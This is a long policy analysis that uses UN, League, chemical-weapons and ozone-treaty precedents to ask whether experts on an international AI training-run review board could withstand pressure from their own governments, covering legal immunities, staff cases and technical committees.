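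State A could go further than the American reservation by declaring, when it joins the AI treaty, that its nationals have no immunity at home. The general law of treaties forbids a reservation that conflicts with a treaty's object and purpose, and one that left reviewers open to trial for their votes surely would. But someone would have to rule on that, and State A would not have to accept the Court's opinion as decisive if it also had a reservation to the disputes clause, as Romania did and China does under the 1946 Convention. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids most of this difficulty because it allows no reservations to its main articles.

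A state that has joined the 1946 Convention remains bound under Section 35 for as long as it is a member of the UN, unless it accepts a revised convention. It can't stay in the UN and withdraw from the immunities because one of its nationals has voted against its wishes. This is another advantage the UN has that an AI treaty might lack.

### Malaysia and Param Cumaraswamy

*Mazilu* established that an expert can have immunity in their own country, but left open who decides whether a particular act is covered. A dispute in Malaysia soon raised that question. The International Court of Justice's *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999) concerned Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian jurist serving as the UN's Special Rapporteur on the Independence of Judges and Lawyers.

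In November 1995 the magazine *International Commercial Litigation* quoted Cumaraswamy in an article about the Malaysian courts. Several plaintiffs sued him for defamation in Kuala Lumpur, claiming a total of $112 million. Secretary-General Kofi Annan issued a note stating that Cumaraswamy had spoken in the course of his mission and was immune. Malaysia's foreign minister then sent the trial court a certificate that left the decision to the judge and did not mention Annan's finding. The judge treated the note as a non-binding opinion and let the case continue, and the higher courts refused to stop it.

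Malaysia had made no reservation to Section 30, so this time the UN could ask for an opinion that the government would have to accept. The International Court of Justice held in April 1999, by fourteen votes to one, that Section 22 applied. The Court's *Court says that Mr. Cumaraswamy is entitled to immunity from legal process* (1999) states that the immunity covered what Cumaraswamy said in the interview.

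The Court treated Cumaraswamy's magazine interview as official work because special rapporteurs regularly spoke to the press, the article gave his UN title, and the Commission on Human Rights later renewed his mandate. It also held that the Secretary-General has the main responsibility for deciding whether a UN agent was acting within their functions. National courts must presume that the Secretary-General's finding is right and may set it aside only for the most compelling reasons. Malaysia should have passed the finding to its judges, who should have settled the question of immunity before anything else. The Court held unanimously that Cumaraswamy should not have to pay any costs the Malaysian courts imposed on him.

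In July 2000, nearly five years after the interview, the High Court in Kuala Lumpur accepted his immunity in one of the suits and struck it out. The law protected him better than it had protected Mazilu, but Malaysia had less at stake than Romania, and the lawsuits came from private plaintiffs. A government could exploit private lawsuits in the same way against a reviewer. If the board refused State A's training run, the company behind it might sue her for remarks about its safety record, and the government could simply not tell the judge that she was immune. Even if she eventually won, she could spend years of her term defending the suit.

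The presumption also has an exception for compelling reasons, and State A's own judges would be the first to decide whether it applies. If they were told that the case involved military secrets, they might well decide that it does.

### The stronger immunity of chemical weapons inspectors

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have more protection while they work. The treaty's Verification Annex gives them a diplomat's inviolability and immunity from criminal and most civil jurisdiction, from their arrival in the inspected state until they leave. It also protects their living quarters, papers, samples and approved equipment. During a visit, the immunity does not depend on whether an act was official. After they leave, it continues for official acts only. The Director-General can waive it, but must do so expressly.

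The Annex would be a good model for visits to data centres. It would protect an inspector's copy of the training code as well as the inspector, and the host government could not detain her over a traffic accident while the training run finished. But the drafters wrote it for visitors, so the protection starts when an inspector enters the host country and ends when she leaves. A state may also reject an inspector in advance when it receives the list of names. The reviewer from State A lives there, votes in meetings and may never inspect anything, so she would gain little protection at home if the founders copied the Annex word for word.

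### What State A could still do

In this example, the reviewer is an expert on mission, like Mazilu, and State A has made no reservations. She votes no, and her government wants to punish her or make sure she votes differently next time.

The police are not allowed to arrest her during her mission. The Court in *Mazilu* counted time at home as part of a mission, so her protection should last for the whole four-year term, not just the weeks when the board meets. As worded, Section 22 even protects her from arrest for something unrelated, such as a tax offence, unless the Director-General waives the immunity. State A would dispute this and could point out that the Court called the experts' immunities "functional". If she were an ordinary staff member, the police could arrest her for the tax offence but not for the vote.

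A prosecution for the vote itself is the easiest case. The board appointed the reviewer to vote, so her immunity covers the vote even after her term ends and even if State A calls it treason. A waiver by the Director-General would be hard to justify, because a trial would frighten every other reviewer and so harm the board's interests. State A would have a better chance if it charged her with something that has no visible link to the board. If that conduct really was private, functional immunity gives her no defence.

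Disclosing secrets is a harder case. Suppose she recognises a secret military design in the "medical" model and tells the other eight members. She spoke in the course of her mission, so she should be immune even if she broke the terms of her security clearance. State A would answer that revealing its secrets can never be part of anyone's mission, and the Director-General would have to decide whether this disclosure was part of hers. If he sided with her, State A's courts would have to presume that he was right. He might still waive her immunity, because a state has a legitimate interest in prosecuting leaks. If she told a journalist instead, *Cumaraswamy* would probably not protect her. Talking to the press was part of a special rapporteur's work, whereas a reviewer would presumably have a duty to keep the file confidential.

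It is unclear whether her immunity stops State A from cancelling her passport. Cancelling it is not legal process, and Section 22 does not mention passports. But the list in Section 22 only gives examples of the immunities "necessary for the independent exercise" of an expert's functions, and a reviewer can't do her job if she can't reach the meeting. The International Court of Justice came close to saying this when it held that rapporteurs must be able to make the contacts they need to prepare and present their reports. The argument would be weaker if the board let her vote by video. The UN can issue its officials with a travel document that member states must recognise, but experts get only a certificate that they are travelling on UN business. Neither document obliges State A to let its own citizen leave.

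Immunities do not protect a reviewer from losing her job, because a state university that dismisses her or a ministry that declines to take her back uses neither the police nor the courts. Romania retired Mazilu from his government posts, and the Court did not rule on whether it was allowed to. Dismissing the reviewer might breach State A's promise not to influence reviewers, if the treaty extended that promise to experts, but the board could only protest. According to the United Nations survey of the 1980s, the Secretary-General complained during that decade that states had found ways besides arrest to interfere in the contracts between officials and their organisations.

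The rules offer almost no protection against pressure on her parents. Section 22 gives no privileges or immunities to an expert's relatives. A staff member's dependent relatives are exempt from immigration restrictions and can get help to return home in an international crisis, but neither helps a father who already lives in State A. The tax office can open a file on him and a prosecutor can charge him, because his daughter's immunity does not extend to him and the Director-General has none to assert on his behalf.

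## Did UN staff withstand pressure from their own governments?

Immunities do little to protect a reviewer's job, passport or family, and governments have used all three against their own nationals. Some of the officials they pressured gave in immediately, some fled abroad, and a few kept their posts for years.

### Italians and Germans at the League

Italian Fascists forced Giuseppe Rocca out of the League of Nations' economic section five years after the League banned its staff from taking outside instructions. Rocca had a 21-year contract, but he was on leave from a ministry in Rome. Tollardo (2014), in *Italy and the League of Nations*, reconstructs the case from his letters and from Italian, French and League archives. In September 1926 Rocca joined an informal visit to Francesco Saverio Nitti, a former Italian prime minister living in exile in France. Bernardo Attolico, the League's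 Italian Under Secretary-General, heard about the visit. By Rocca's account, Attolico had been pushing all the Italian staff to join the Fascist Party, and he now threatened Rocca, his colleagues and his family. In March 1927, after a violent argument, a visiting Italian statistician gave Rocca a letter that was supposed to end his dispute with the regime. The letter was a resignation, and Rocca signed it without reading it.

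Rocca sailed for North America in June, about two weeks before his passport expired. From Toronto he wrote to explain what had happened and to ask for his job back, but Secretary-General Sir Eric Drummond had already ended his contract without calling the disciplinary committee. Drummond had known since February, about three weeks before the resignation, that Rocca was in trouble. He had told his deputy to keep it confidential because "the slightest publicity might do incalculable harm". The man threatening Rocca was a senior colleague bound by the same staff rules, and the League did nothing to stop him.

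Three years later, Italy and Germany tried to shorten League contracts. *The German Attempt to Reform the League* (Lee, 1977) describes how their delegates opposed long-term contracts for everyone except translators and technicians, but were outvoted as a minority of two. According to *League of Nations*, a newspaper report from August 1930, the Italian government worried about mediocre officials whom nobody could remove. Short contracts would also have made it easy to remove good officials who displeased the Italian government.

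In December 1937 Mussolini took Italy out of the League of Nations and ordered the Italians on its staff to resign. At a meeting in the Italian consulate in Geneva, officials were told that they would not be pressured, but with a hint that anyone who stayed would have to take the consequences (Dominion, *Italians at Geneva*, 1937). Six of the seven Italians in the senior grades resigned. The foreign ministry found them other posts because Mussolini did not want them to suffer for obeying.

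Typists and manual workers had worse prospects in Italy, and some of them refused to resign. Berthe Albanesi, a shorthand typist who had become Italian by marriage, wrote to the consul that she knew nothing of her husband's country, not even the language, and saw no point in giving up her job. In February 1938 Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that the League had employed 31 Italians the previous October, and that five had since left and five more had given notice (Hansard, 1938). Tollardo found that only a few stayed in the end.

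Pietro Stoppani, who directed the economic relations section, was the only senior Italian to refuse. He wrote to Mussolini that he was used to thinking and acting independently, and that he had no real prospect of an equivalent job in Italy. He had lived abroad for about thirty years and would qualify for a generous League pension in March 1939. He worked for the League until October of that year. Rome could do little to him in Geneva, although it did warn the Bulgarian government before he visited on a League mission that he was a very unwelcome person. Stoppani seems to have believed in the League's work, but refusing was also easier for him than for Rocca, whose ministry could recall him, because Stoppani's salary, pension and friends were all outside Italy.

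The evidence about German officials is thinner. Almost all who arrived in the 1920s had their government's confidence, and most came from the foreign ministry or a related ministry, so the government may not have needed to pressure them. Jost Terhaar, who ran the League's Berlin office, resigned in November 1933, soon after Germany announced its withdrawal. Leu (2023), in *Profoundly Cosmopolitan of Heart and Spirit*, reports that Terhaar gave a job offer from the chemical company IG Farben as his reason. Eleven other Germans were still on the League's staff list in October 1937, four years after their country left.

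### The American loyalty investigations

Trygve Lie, the UN's first Secretary-General, began by asking his host government, the United States, to check the character and records of people he might employ. It answered, correctly, that choosing staff was his prerogative. Aamir Ali, a former head of personnel at the International Labour Organization (ILO), recounts this in an essay in *90th anniversary of the founding of the International Civil Service*, a collection from AAFI-AFICS, an association of retired officials.

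By 1952 the US government had reversed its position. A Senate subcommittee under Pat McCarran and a federal grand jury in New York questioned American UN staff about communism. Some refused to answer, citing the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves.

Lie asked three jurists what to do. *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat* (1976) quotes their report of November 1952, which advised him not to employ anyone he had reasonable grounds to believe had engaged, or was likely to engage, in subversive activities against the host country. Few people could prove that they were unlikely to engage in such activities. Lie dismissed officials who had refused to answer, including some with permanent contracts. He also let FBI agents fingerprint and question American staff inside the UN building. His successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, ordered the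 agents out in late 1953.

In January 1953 President Truman made the checks routine by signing *Executive Order 10422* (Truman Library), which cites the jurists' advice in its preamble. Under the system that followed, the US government investigated Americans who worked for the UN or had applied to. An International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board then gave an opinion on each person's loyalty to the United States, and the government passed it to the head of the organisation concerned. These opinions were advisory, but a Secretary-General who ignored one would have had to defend that decision to the country that hosted the UN and paid the largest share of its budget.

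Twenty-one of the dismissed officials took their cases to the UN's administrative tribunal, and in August 1953 it found for eleven of them. It held that relying on a constitutional right was not serious misconduct. The tribunal ordered the UN to reinstate four of the eleven. Hammarskjöld refused, so the tribunal awarded those four money instead, which brought the total awarded to the eleven to about $180,000.

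The United States did not want the UN to pay. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse, and in July 1954 the Court ruled by nine votes to three that it could not. The opinion, known as *Effect of Awards*, reasoned that the tribunal the Assembly had set up was a real court whose judgments bound the organisation. The UN paid, but the eleven staff members did not get their jobs back.

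A second group of Americans worked in Paris for UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. David Leff, Peter Duberg, Annette Wilcox and a colleague named Bernstein refused to cooperate with the Loyalty Board, which then reported doubts about their loyalty. UNESCO's Director-General, Luther Evans, also an American, decided they lacked the integrity the job required and let their contracts run out at the end of 1954.

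The ILO's tribunal, which also heard complaints from UNESCO staff, ruled against Evans in 1955. It distinguished loyalty to a state from integrity, and held that a Director-General could not help carry out one member state's policy. Tavadian quotes the Leff judgment's warning that, if Evans had been right, any of UNESCO's then 72 member states could have accused one of its own citizens of disloyalty and demanded the same help against him. The tribunal thought this would leave every international official insecure in matters of conscience. Its reasoning fits an AI board well. If the board dropped a reviewer from State A because her government called her disloyal, it could hardly refuse to do the same when State B denounced one of its own nationals.

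UNESCO's Executive Board disputed the tribunal's right to hear the cases, arguing in effect that a fixed-term contract simply ends. The International Court of Justice (1956) let the judgments stand. This helped staff on short contracts, because declining to renew a contract is the easiest way for an organisation to do what a government wants without dismissing anyone.

Neither tribunal could stop the American government from investigating people, and the loyalty checks went on for another thirty years until American judges stopped them. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), the case of a man who had applied to the World Health Organization, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit held that the order's terms violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech and association. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania went further in *Hinton v. Devine* (1986). According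 to Roy's *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*, the judge found the whole order unconstitutional and forbade the government to advise international organisations about any American's loyalty.

The screening lasted 33 years, even though Article 100 of the UN Charter was in force the whole time. The judges ended the screening by applying the American Constitution. A reviewer could count on similar protection only if State A's courts were willing to rule against the government on a matter it called national security.

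### Soviet-bloc staff on loan

The Soviet Union never accepted that an official could be independent of her government, so it sent people to the UN on secondment. According to Ali, Moscow presented candidates and left the organisation little or no choice. Those appointed stayed for two to five years and then went home. In the mid-1970s, only one Soviet national in the UN Secretariat had a permanent appointment.

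Soviet officials also had to hand their UN salaries to their country's mission, which returned a smaller sum in line with what Soviet diplomats earned. The UN paid them well so that they would not depend on anyone else, and this arrangement cancelled the effect. (The United States sometimes tops up the pay of federal employees who work for international organisations, but it may pay the difference only after they have left the organisation and returned to government service.)

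UN managers adapted to this pressure. *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat* reports that when the UN extended the contract of a Czechoslovak official, Levcik, for a few months over his government's objections, its director of personnel wrote to the Czechoslovak mission that the extension was exceptional and that close consultation with the authorities remained "our rule". The Secretariat also appears not to have seriously considered Eastern Europeans living abroad who applied without going through their governments. Eastern European governments had acquired something close to the right of approval that the states meeting in London in 1945 had refused to give governments.

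An official who refused to go home could lose his nationality. The organisation then had to choose between keeping a useful employee and appeasing an angry member state. Ali recalls that it sometimes kept the employee and sometimes let the contract lapse.

The UN faced that choice over Vladimir Yakimetz, who had come from the Soviet Union in 1977 as a translator on a five-year contract and later moved to planning work. In February 1983, with his contract extended to that December, he asked for asylum in the United States and resigned from Soviet service. The UN put him on paid leave and barred him from its building. His supervisors rated his work highly and he applied for a permanent post, but the Secretary-General let his contract expire. His case later led the International Court to say that a staff tribunal cannot judge a state.

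The UN's tribunal rejected Yakimetz's complaint. It reasoned that a secondment needs the agreement of the government, the organisation and the official, so he could not have expected an extension that Moscow did not support. His case then went to the International Court of Justice through a review procedure that the General Assembly had created in 1955, after the dispute over compensation for the dismissed Americans. In 1987 the Court found, by eleven votes to three, that the tribunal had made no error of law about the Charter.

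The Yakimetz judgment is probably the most worrying one for a reviewer on loan from State A. Leff and his colleagues had contracts with UNESCO alone, and the tribunal could ask whether UNESCO had treated them properly. But Yakimetz's government was a party to his arrangement from the start. He kept his freedom because he was already in New York and the United States was willing to take him in.

Alicja Wesołowska, a Polish member of the UN staff, stopped in Warsaw in August 1979 on her way to a new post in Mongolia. The authorities arrested her, and in March 1980 a military court convicted her of espionage after a closed trial and sentenced her to seven years in prison. Poland refused the UN's requests to see her and to observe the trial. Her colleagues campaigned for her through the staff union. Poland released her in 1984, after four and a half years.

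Poland maintained that spying was not an official act, so her immunity did not cover it. The UN could not check this claim because it had no access to her or the evidence. If State A arrests a reviewer and classifies the file, the reviewer's Director-General will be equally unable to check the state's claims.

The Soviet government eventually gave up the practice voluntarily, without a court order. In July 1988 its deputy foreign minister said, "We were wrong toward the international civil service", and announced that Moscow would accept permanent contracts. The change was part of a broader turn in Soviet policy towards the UN.

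### Two senior Chinese officials

When the People's Republic of China took over China's seat at the UN in 1971, it did not try to push out the staff the UN had recruited while Taiwan's government held the seat. It treated them all as Chinese and let those who wished take its passports. Some of its own early recruits joined on career contracts, which the Soviet Union would not have allowed at the time.

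Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat, headed the UN's department of economic and social affairs from 2012 to 2017. In December 2018 he told an audience on Chinese state television that an international civil servant must firmly defend his country's interests where its sovereignty and security are concerned. His example was Dolkun Isa, an activist for the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Isa attended a UN forum on indigenous peoples in April 2017 as the accredited guest of a non-governmental organisation. Wu said he had UN security guards remove Isa from the building.

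Wu evidently expected his audience to approve. His remarks do not show that Beijing had instructed him, and it may not have needed to. But by his own account, he broke his promise to act only in the UN's interests. He had left the UN by the time he spoke, so it could no longer dismiss or censure him. Without the broadcast, the public would have known only that guards had escorted a man out of a meeting, and an AI reviewer's vote on a training run would reveal even less.

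In 2016 the member states of Interpol, the international police organisation, elected Meng Hongwei as its president while he was a vice-minister of public security in China. He kept both positions, so he answered to both Interpol and the Chinese government. Interpol is not part of the UN, and its president chairs its governing bodies while a secretary general runs the staff. Meng flew to China in late September 2018 and disappeared. On 7 October the Chinese authorities announced that they were investigating him. Interpol received his resignation the same day, and accepted it. Its secretary general said that the organisation's rules gave him no power to look into what had happened.

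The Communist Party expelled Meng in March 2019, accusing him of corruption and of refusing to carry out the party leadership's decisions, among other charges. He pleaded guilty to taking bribes, and in January 2020 a court sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison. He may well have taken the money. No public evidence links the case to his work at Interpol, and his position in the ministry gave Beijing plenty of other reasons to remove him. But because he was a serving Chinese official, his government could treat his arrest as an internal disciplinary matter, and Interpol had no argument against this. A reviewer who kept a post in State A's ministry of technology would put her board in the same position.

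### UN staff held in Yemen

The largest current case is in Yemen, where the Houthis, an armed movement, have controlled the capital and much of the north since 2014. They seized 13 UN staff in a wave of raids in June 2024 and have taken many more since. By June 2026 they held 73, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for release of personnel detained by Houthis in Yemen* (2026). In October, Patrika's *यमन में हूतियों की कैद में 77 UN कर्मचारी* (2026), a Hindi news report, put the number at 77, including former staff, and said that eight aid workers accused of spying could face the death penalty.

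The Houthis released one man that month, Sami al-Kalabi of the UN envoy's office, whom they had held since 2024 (News' *UN welcomes release of staffer detained by Houthis in Yemen* (2026)). At the end of October they handed over the body of another detainee, Mohammad el Shami. His family said he had died about a month earlier and they had only just been told. He was the second UN staff member to die in Houthi custody. Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026) reports that the UN asked for an independent investigation and access to the others. On 25 November the Houthis still held around 70, according to Xinhua's *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen* (2026).

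The UN rightly pointed out in June that the immunity of its staff also covers Yemeni nationals. The Houthis have not accepted this, so the UN has had to rely on negotiation, which has freed few people. It also has little left to withhold to put pressure on them, because its aid is meant for the population and the detentions have already cut back its work in Yemen.

The Houthis are not Yemen's internationally recognised government, and a state that had signed an AI treaty would have more to lose by behaving this way. But recognised governments have behaved similarly. In 1990, Ali counted more than a dozen that had seriously violated their obligations to international staff. Their methods included arrest, abduction and the refusal of exit visas.

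### What decided each case

| What decided the matter | Cases | What the officials got |
|---|---|---|
| A staff tribunal ruled against the employer | The eleven Americans at the UN; Leff, Duberg, Wilcox and Bernstein at UNESCO | A judgment in their favour; the UN paid its eleven but did not take them back |
| The organisation gave way to a government | Rocca; the Americans whom Lie dismissed; Yakimetz | The loss of their posts, which a tribunal later partly made good for some of the Americans |
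| The authorities had the person in their hands | Wesołowska; Meng; the UN staff in Yemen | Prison, and for two men in Yemen, death |

Staff tribunals helped when a government had acted through the organisation, because they could judge the organisation's actions. One helped José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons organisation, who won compensation after the United States had him removed. Tribunals cannot free someone a government has imprisoned. It took a revolution to free Mazilu, even though he had a unanimous opinion from the International Court of Justice. Nor can a staff tribunal lift the sanctions that the American staff of the International Criminal Court face.

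The reviewer from State A might not get as far as Leff did. The UN's tribunals hear complaints from staff, so a part-time expert could use one only if the AI treaty gave her access. Her complaint would also have to be about a decision by her employer. UN judges have compensated officials on fixed-term contracts who had good reason to expect renewal. But if State A nominates someone else for her seat, the board has made no decision for her to challenge.

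Stoppani and the typists who stayed in Geneva did not need a tribunal because they lived outside Italy, their employer was willing to keep them, and they could manage without their government's favour. Rocca's employer knew about the threats and let him go. His superiors in the economic section tried unsuccessfully to keep him for a few more months.

Quiet pressure leaves few records, so these cases can't show how often officials resist. Rocca's would have looked like an ordinary transfer back to Rome if he had gone home as planned. Historians know it wasn't one because he fled and wrote letters that his correspondents kept. Ali quotes the head of the World Health Organization, who complained in 1987 that governments pressing for senior jobs for their nationals sometimes hinted that their voluntary contributions depended on the answer. Ali also describes officials who had always refused to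 ask their governments for help with a promotion, until they saw colleagues do it successfully and felt they had no alternative. An official who was promoted because her government made a phone call has no reason to complain to a tribunal. An American who decided not to apply to the UN after reading about the Loyalty Board in 1960 would have left no file.

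## What happened to experts on technical bodies?

Most of the people in those cases were salaried staff, and few had to make a ruling that a government was waiting for. An AI reviewer would have more in common with the part-time experts who advise on how far a state's rights to the seabed extend, or whether farmers may keep using a banned pesticide. The pesticide committee is the closest precedent, because its members reviewed requests to keep using something states had agreed to give up. The biggest requests came from the United States.

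### The committee on methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills soil pests but also damages the ozone layer. Strawberry and tomato growers relied on it heavily. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by the start of 2005, and developing countries by 2015. After that, a government could ask for an exemption for a "critical" use.

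The government decided for itself whether losing the gas would seriously disrupt a market, and the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee examined the rest of its case. Members asked whether growers had a substitute that worked and made economic sense, whether they had cut their use as far as they could, whether stockpiles could meet the need, and whether anyone was developing alternatives. Their advice went to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a group of about twenty experts, and then to a meeting of all the member states, which made the decision. Unlike the committee, the AI board would make the decision itself.

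The independence rule is in the UN Environment Programme's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, which the member states adopted in 2012. Members serve as individual experts "irrespective of the source of their nominations" and accept no instruction from governments, industries, campaign groups or other organisations. The same rule had applied since 1996. It covers companies more clearly than Article 100 does, but it binds only the experts, and the terms of reference do not commit states to leaving them alone.

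Governments keep much control over who serves. Only an expert's own government can nominate her to TEAP, and she can stay beyond four years only if it renominates her. The co-chairs of the methyl bromide committee choose its ordinary members, but must first consult fully with each candidate's government. Removing a member takes two-thirds of TEAP, and she can appeal to the member states. A government that dislikes an expert's work therefore can't recall her mid-term, but it can decline to renominate her when her term ends.

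UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) describes the committee's members and their funding just as the first exemptions came up for decision. A trust fund covered travel for experts from developing countries. The others had to find their own funding, normally from the government, organisation or company that employed them, and almost nobody was paid for their time. Most people who understood methyl bromide well had learned about it by studying, regulating or selling it. Of the 39 members, 21 worked for government bodies. Eight members were from the United States, and five of those worked for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Department of Agriculture. Two members worked for fumigation businesses and another for a Japanese fumigators' association.

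### The disputes over American requests

Pressure on the committee began years before it had any exemptions to review. While states were still arguing over a date for the ban, an official at the US Department of Agriculture wrote to the committee's chairman, Jonathan Banks, accusing him of trying to mislead governments about the availability of substitutes. Fred Pearce reported in *New Scientist* that Banks admitted parts of a committee report had changed but denied deceiving anyone. Banks said he was "horrified and disgusted" by the political pressure and misinformation from some of the industry's defenders. He worked for Australia's national research organisation, so a US official had little hold over his career. He was still co-chairing the committee in early 2004 and still a member in 2024.

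For 2005, the first year of the ban, developed countries asked for 18,704 tonnes, including 10,754 for the United States. Banks told a special meeting in Montreal that when the committee could not verify a claim, it gave the requesting government the "benefit of the doubt", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004). Many delegates were unhappy about this.

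The committee also had no figures on stockpiles in that round, although a government was supposed to get an exemption only if stockpiles could not meet the need. The EPA published some in 2006, and TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) repeats them. American companies had held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than their government had requested for all of 2005. Some of this may not have been available to the growers who needed it, since the stocks were private property, but the committee should still have known about it. State A would have the same advantage over an AI board, because it would supply most of the evidence about its own run and so might get the answer it wanted even from honest reviewers.

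At the Montreal meeting, the California Strawberry Commission, a growers' body, asked for a change to its proposed exemption. The American delegation invited the committee to comment, and the committee suggested that countries be flexible and make the change. The European Community (EC), which negotiated for the EU, objected. By the end of the meeting, the committee was saying that delegates had misunderstood it and that it had made no such suggestion. Meanwhile, senior American officials denied rumours that the United States might leave the treaty.

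The states approved the amounts the committee had recommended, with a change for Spain. Later additions brought the American exemption for 2005, the first year of the ban, to 9,553 tonnes. That was more than the 7,674 tonnes the country had used in 2002, according to EPA data cited by the campaign group PAN North America. The United States and eight other countries put on record that the experts must not apply standards the states had not approved.

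That became the main dispute in Prague eight months later. The committee had proposed cuts of about 20% for 2006, and the American delegation called its recommendations "somewhat arbitrary". The committee replied that it had judged each request individually and was not making policy. But Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–26 November 2004* (2004) reports that one member more or less admitted that the cuts had no technical basis and were a gentle way to end uses the committee should have rejected the year before.

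The Americans' criticism of the method had some merit. The committee had been too generous in its first round and tried to correct this with a rule of thumb, which let governments that wanted more methyl bromide present themselves as defenders of science. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, attended the meeting and thought the committee "did a good job of standing its ground". The states approved part of what governments wanted for 2006 and left the disputed remainder to another special meeting. The United States eventually got 8,082 of the 9,386 tonnes it had requested, a cut of 14%.

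There was also a respectable case for the exemptions. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2006), one speaker said that the federal government had spent more than $200 million on alternatives and that nobody had found a substitute that worked everywhere. But Gareau (2010), a sociologist, finds that industry interests largely dominated the representation of civil society in ozone politics, especially where the science was uncertain.

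Governments and growers pressured the committee as a whole, mostly in open meetings and by attacking its methods. It is not publicly known whether the five federal employees on the committee heard anything from their superiors in private. Their government had little need to threaten them, since it already paid their salaries and normally their travel fares.

### Procedures and conflicts of interest

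The Prague meeting also changed how the committee worked. Under UNEP's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*, a government could answer the committee's first findings, meet its members during the summer negotiations and submit new evidence to appeal against a cut. The committee had to support each cut with references and show where an alternative was feasible in similar circumstances. The states would approve its general assumptions every year.

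These changes made arbitrary cuts harder, but they also gave a determined government several more chances to argue with the experts judging it. As a safeguard, these exchanges had to rest on written evidence and appear in the committee's reports. The committee was also to recommend an exemption if the government's own regulators had not approved a substitute and nothing else was feasible, so a state could strengthen its case by being slow to license the alternatives.

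The 2004 meeting postponed the issue of conflicts of interest. At the time, members marked their interests on a form with thirteen categories, from working for an applicant to being a citizen of the requesting country. Citizenship was the only category they did not have to declare. Depending on the interest, a member left the room, stayed but spoke only to answer technical questions, or took part as usual. The co-chairs kept the forms.

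The 2012 rules are stricter. Members disclose their interests every year, report any important change within 30 days and name whoever funds their participation. They should also disclose significant advice they have given a government on carrying out the treaty. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict. If a TEAP member won't step aside, three-quarters of her colleagues can exclude her from a defined area of work. UNEP publishes current declarations on its *Methyl Bromide TOC Members* page. In one, a self-employed consultant states that UNEP covers her travel and pays her a fee for administrative work, and that she does the rest unpaid.

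One of these rules would help with the problem of the reviewer's security clearance. It lets a member withhold an interest if disclosing it would harm national security or reveal confidential government or commercial information, but she must declare that she is withholding something and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. The reviewer from State A could follow this rule without revealing the secret military design. But the other eight members would lose her expertise on those topics, and State A could exclude an inconvenient reviewer from a discussion by briefing her on something related and classified.

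The rules treat a pending job application as a conflict of interest, but not the possibility of applying later, which the drafters considered too speculative. A reviewer would therefore not have to declare that she hoped State A would give her a laboratory to run after her term.

### How the approved amounts changed

TEAP has published what each country asked for and what the states approved. The figures below are in tonnes.

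| Year of use | United States, requested | United States, approved | All developed countries, approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 16,050 |
| 2006 | 9,386 | 8,082 | 13,418 |
| 2008 | 6,415 | 5,356 | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,388 | 2,055 | 2,343 |
| 2013 | 692 | 562 | 611 |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 | 270 |
| 2017 | 3 | 0 | 35 |

The total has since fallen to almost nothing. For 2025, the states approved 2.85 tonnes, all for strawberry plants in Canada, which promised not to ask for any in 2026. The states recorded this in UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8*, where they called the committee's work "science-based, independent and robust".

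The committee deserves only part of the credit for the decline, which came mainly from smaller requests. In most years the United States received between 80% and 98% of what it requested. Growers were finding substitutes but also using up stockpiles, so it is hard to tell how quickly they changed their methods. The EC received 76% of its request for 2005 and 56% for 2007, while the United States received 89% and 91%. The states and their experts may have been softer on the Americans, but the crops and available substitutes also differed, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell.

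Still, the system survived a quarrel with its most powerful member, and the exemptions shrank. It helped that each exemption lasted only one year. If the committee was too generous in one round, it could recommend less in the next, and a farmer who got too much gas in 2005 did limited harm. But a board that wrongly approved State A's training run would have about ten weeks to correct the mistake before the model was finished, and refusing the next request would not undo it.

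### Two commissions on the seabed

A coastal state has rights to the oil, gas and minerals in its seabed out to 200 nautical miles, and further if the geology supports a claim. The 21 geologists, geophysicists and hydrographers on the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf examine claims beyond 200 miles. If a state sets its boundary on the basis of their recommendations, the boundary is final and binding.

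Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states nominate their own nationals and elect the commission's members for renewable five-year terms. Members serve in a personal capacity, and their rules of procedure forbid them to seek or receive instructions from any government. But the state that nominated a member has to pay her expenses while she does the commission's work, though a voluntary fund helps developing countries with the cost. A government that lost interest in its expert, or patience with her, could keep her from attending by refusing to pay for her travel.

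When a state submits a claim to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, seven members study it first. They can't include anyone from that state or anyone who gave it scientific advice on the claim, but both may take part when the full commission considers the result. The commission has been willing to disappoint a major power. Russia submitted the first claim in 2001, covering a large part of the central Arctic Ocean, and the next year the commission asked for a revised one, even though a Russian, Yuri Kazmin, had chaired it since it began work in 1997. Russia returned with more data in 2015, and the commission accepted most of the new claim in 2023. The commission deliberates in private, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone pressured its members during those two decades. Russia could, however, improve its case without pressuring anyone, by sending ships to collect evidence.

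The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its Legal and Technical Commission reviews the applications. States nominate the commission's experts, and the authority's 36-state Council elects them for five years. The nominating governments generally pay their costs, with a voluntary fund for members from developing countries. Members may have no financial interest in seabed exploration or mining, and they must keep industrial secrets even after they leave. Yet some have worked for national research institutes that hold exploration contracts, which gives their employers a stake in the commission's decisions even if the members have no financial interest of their own.

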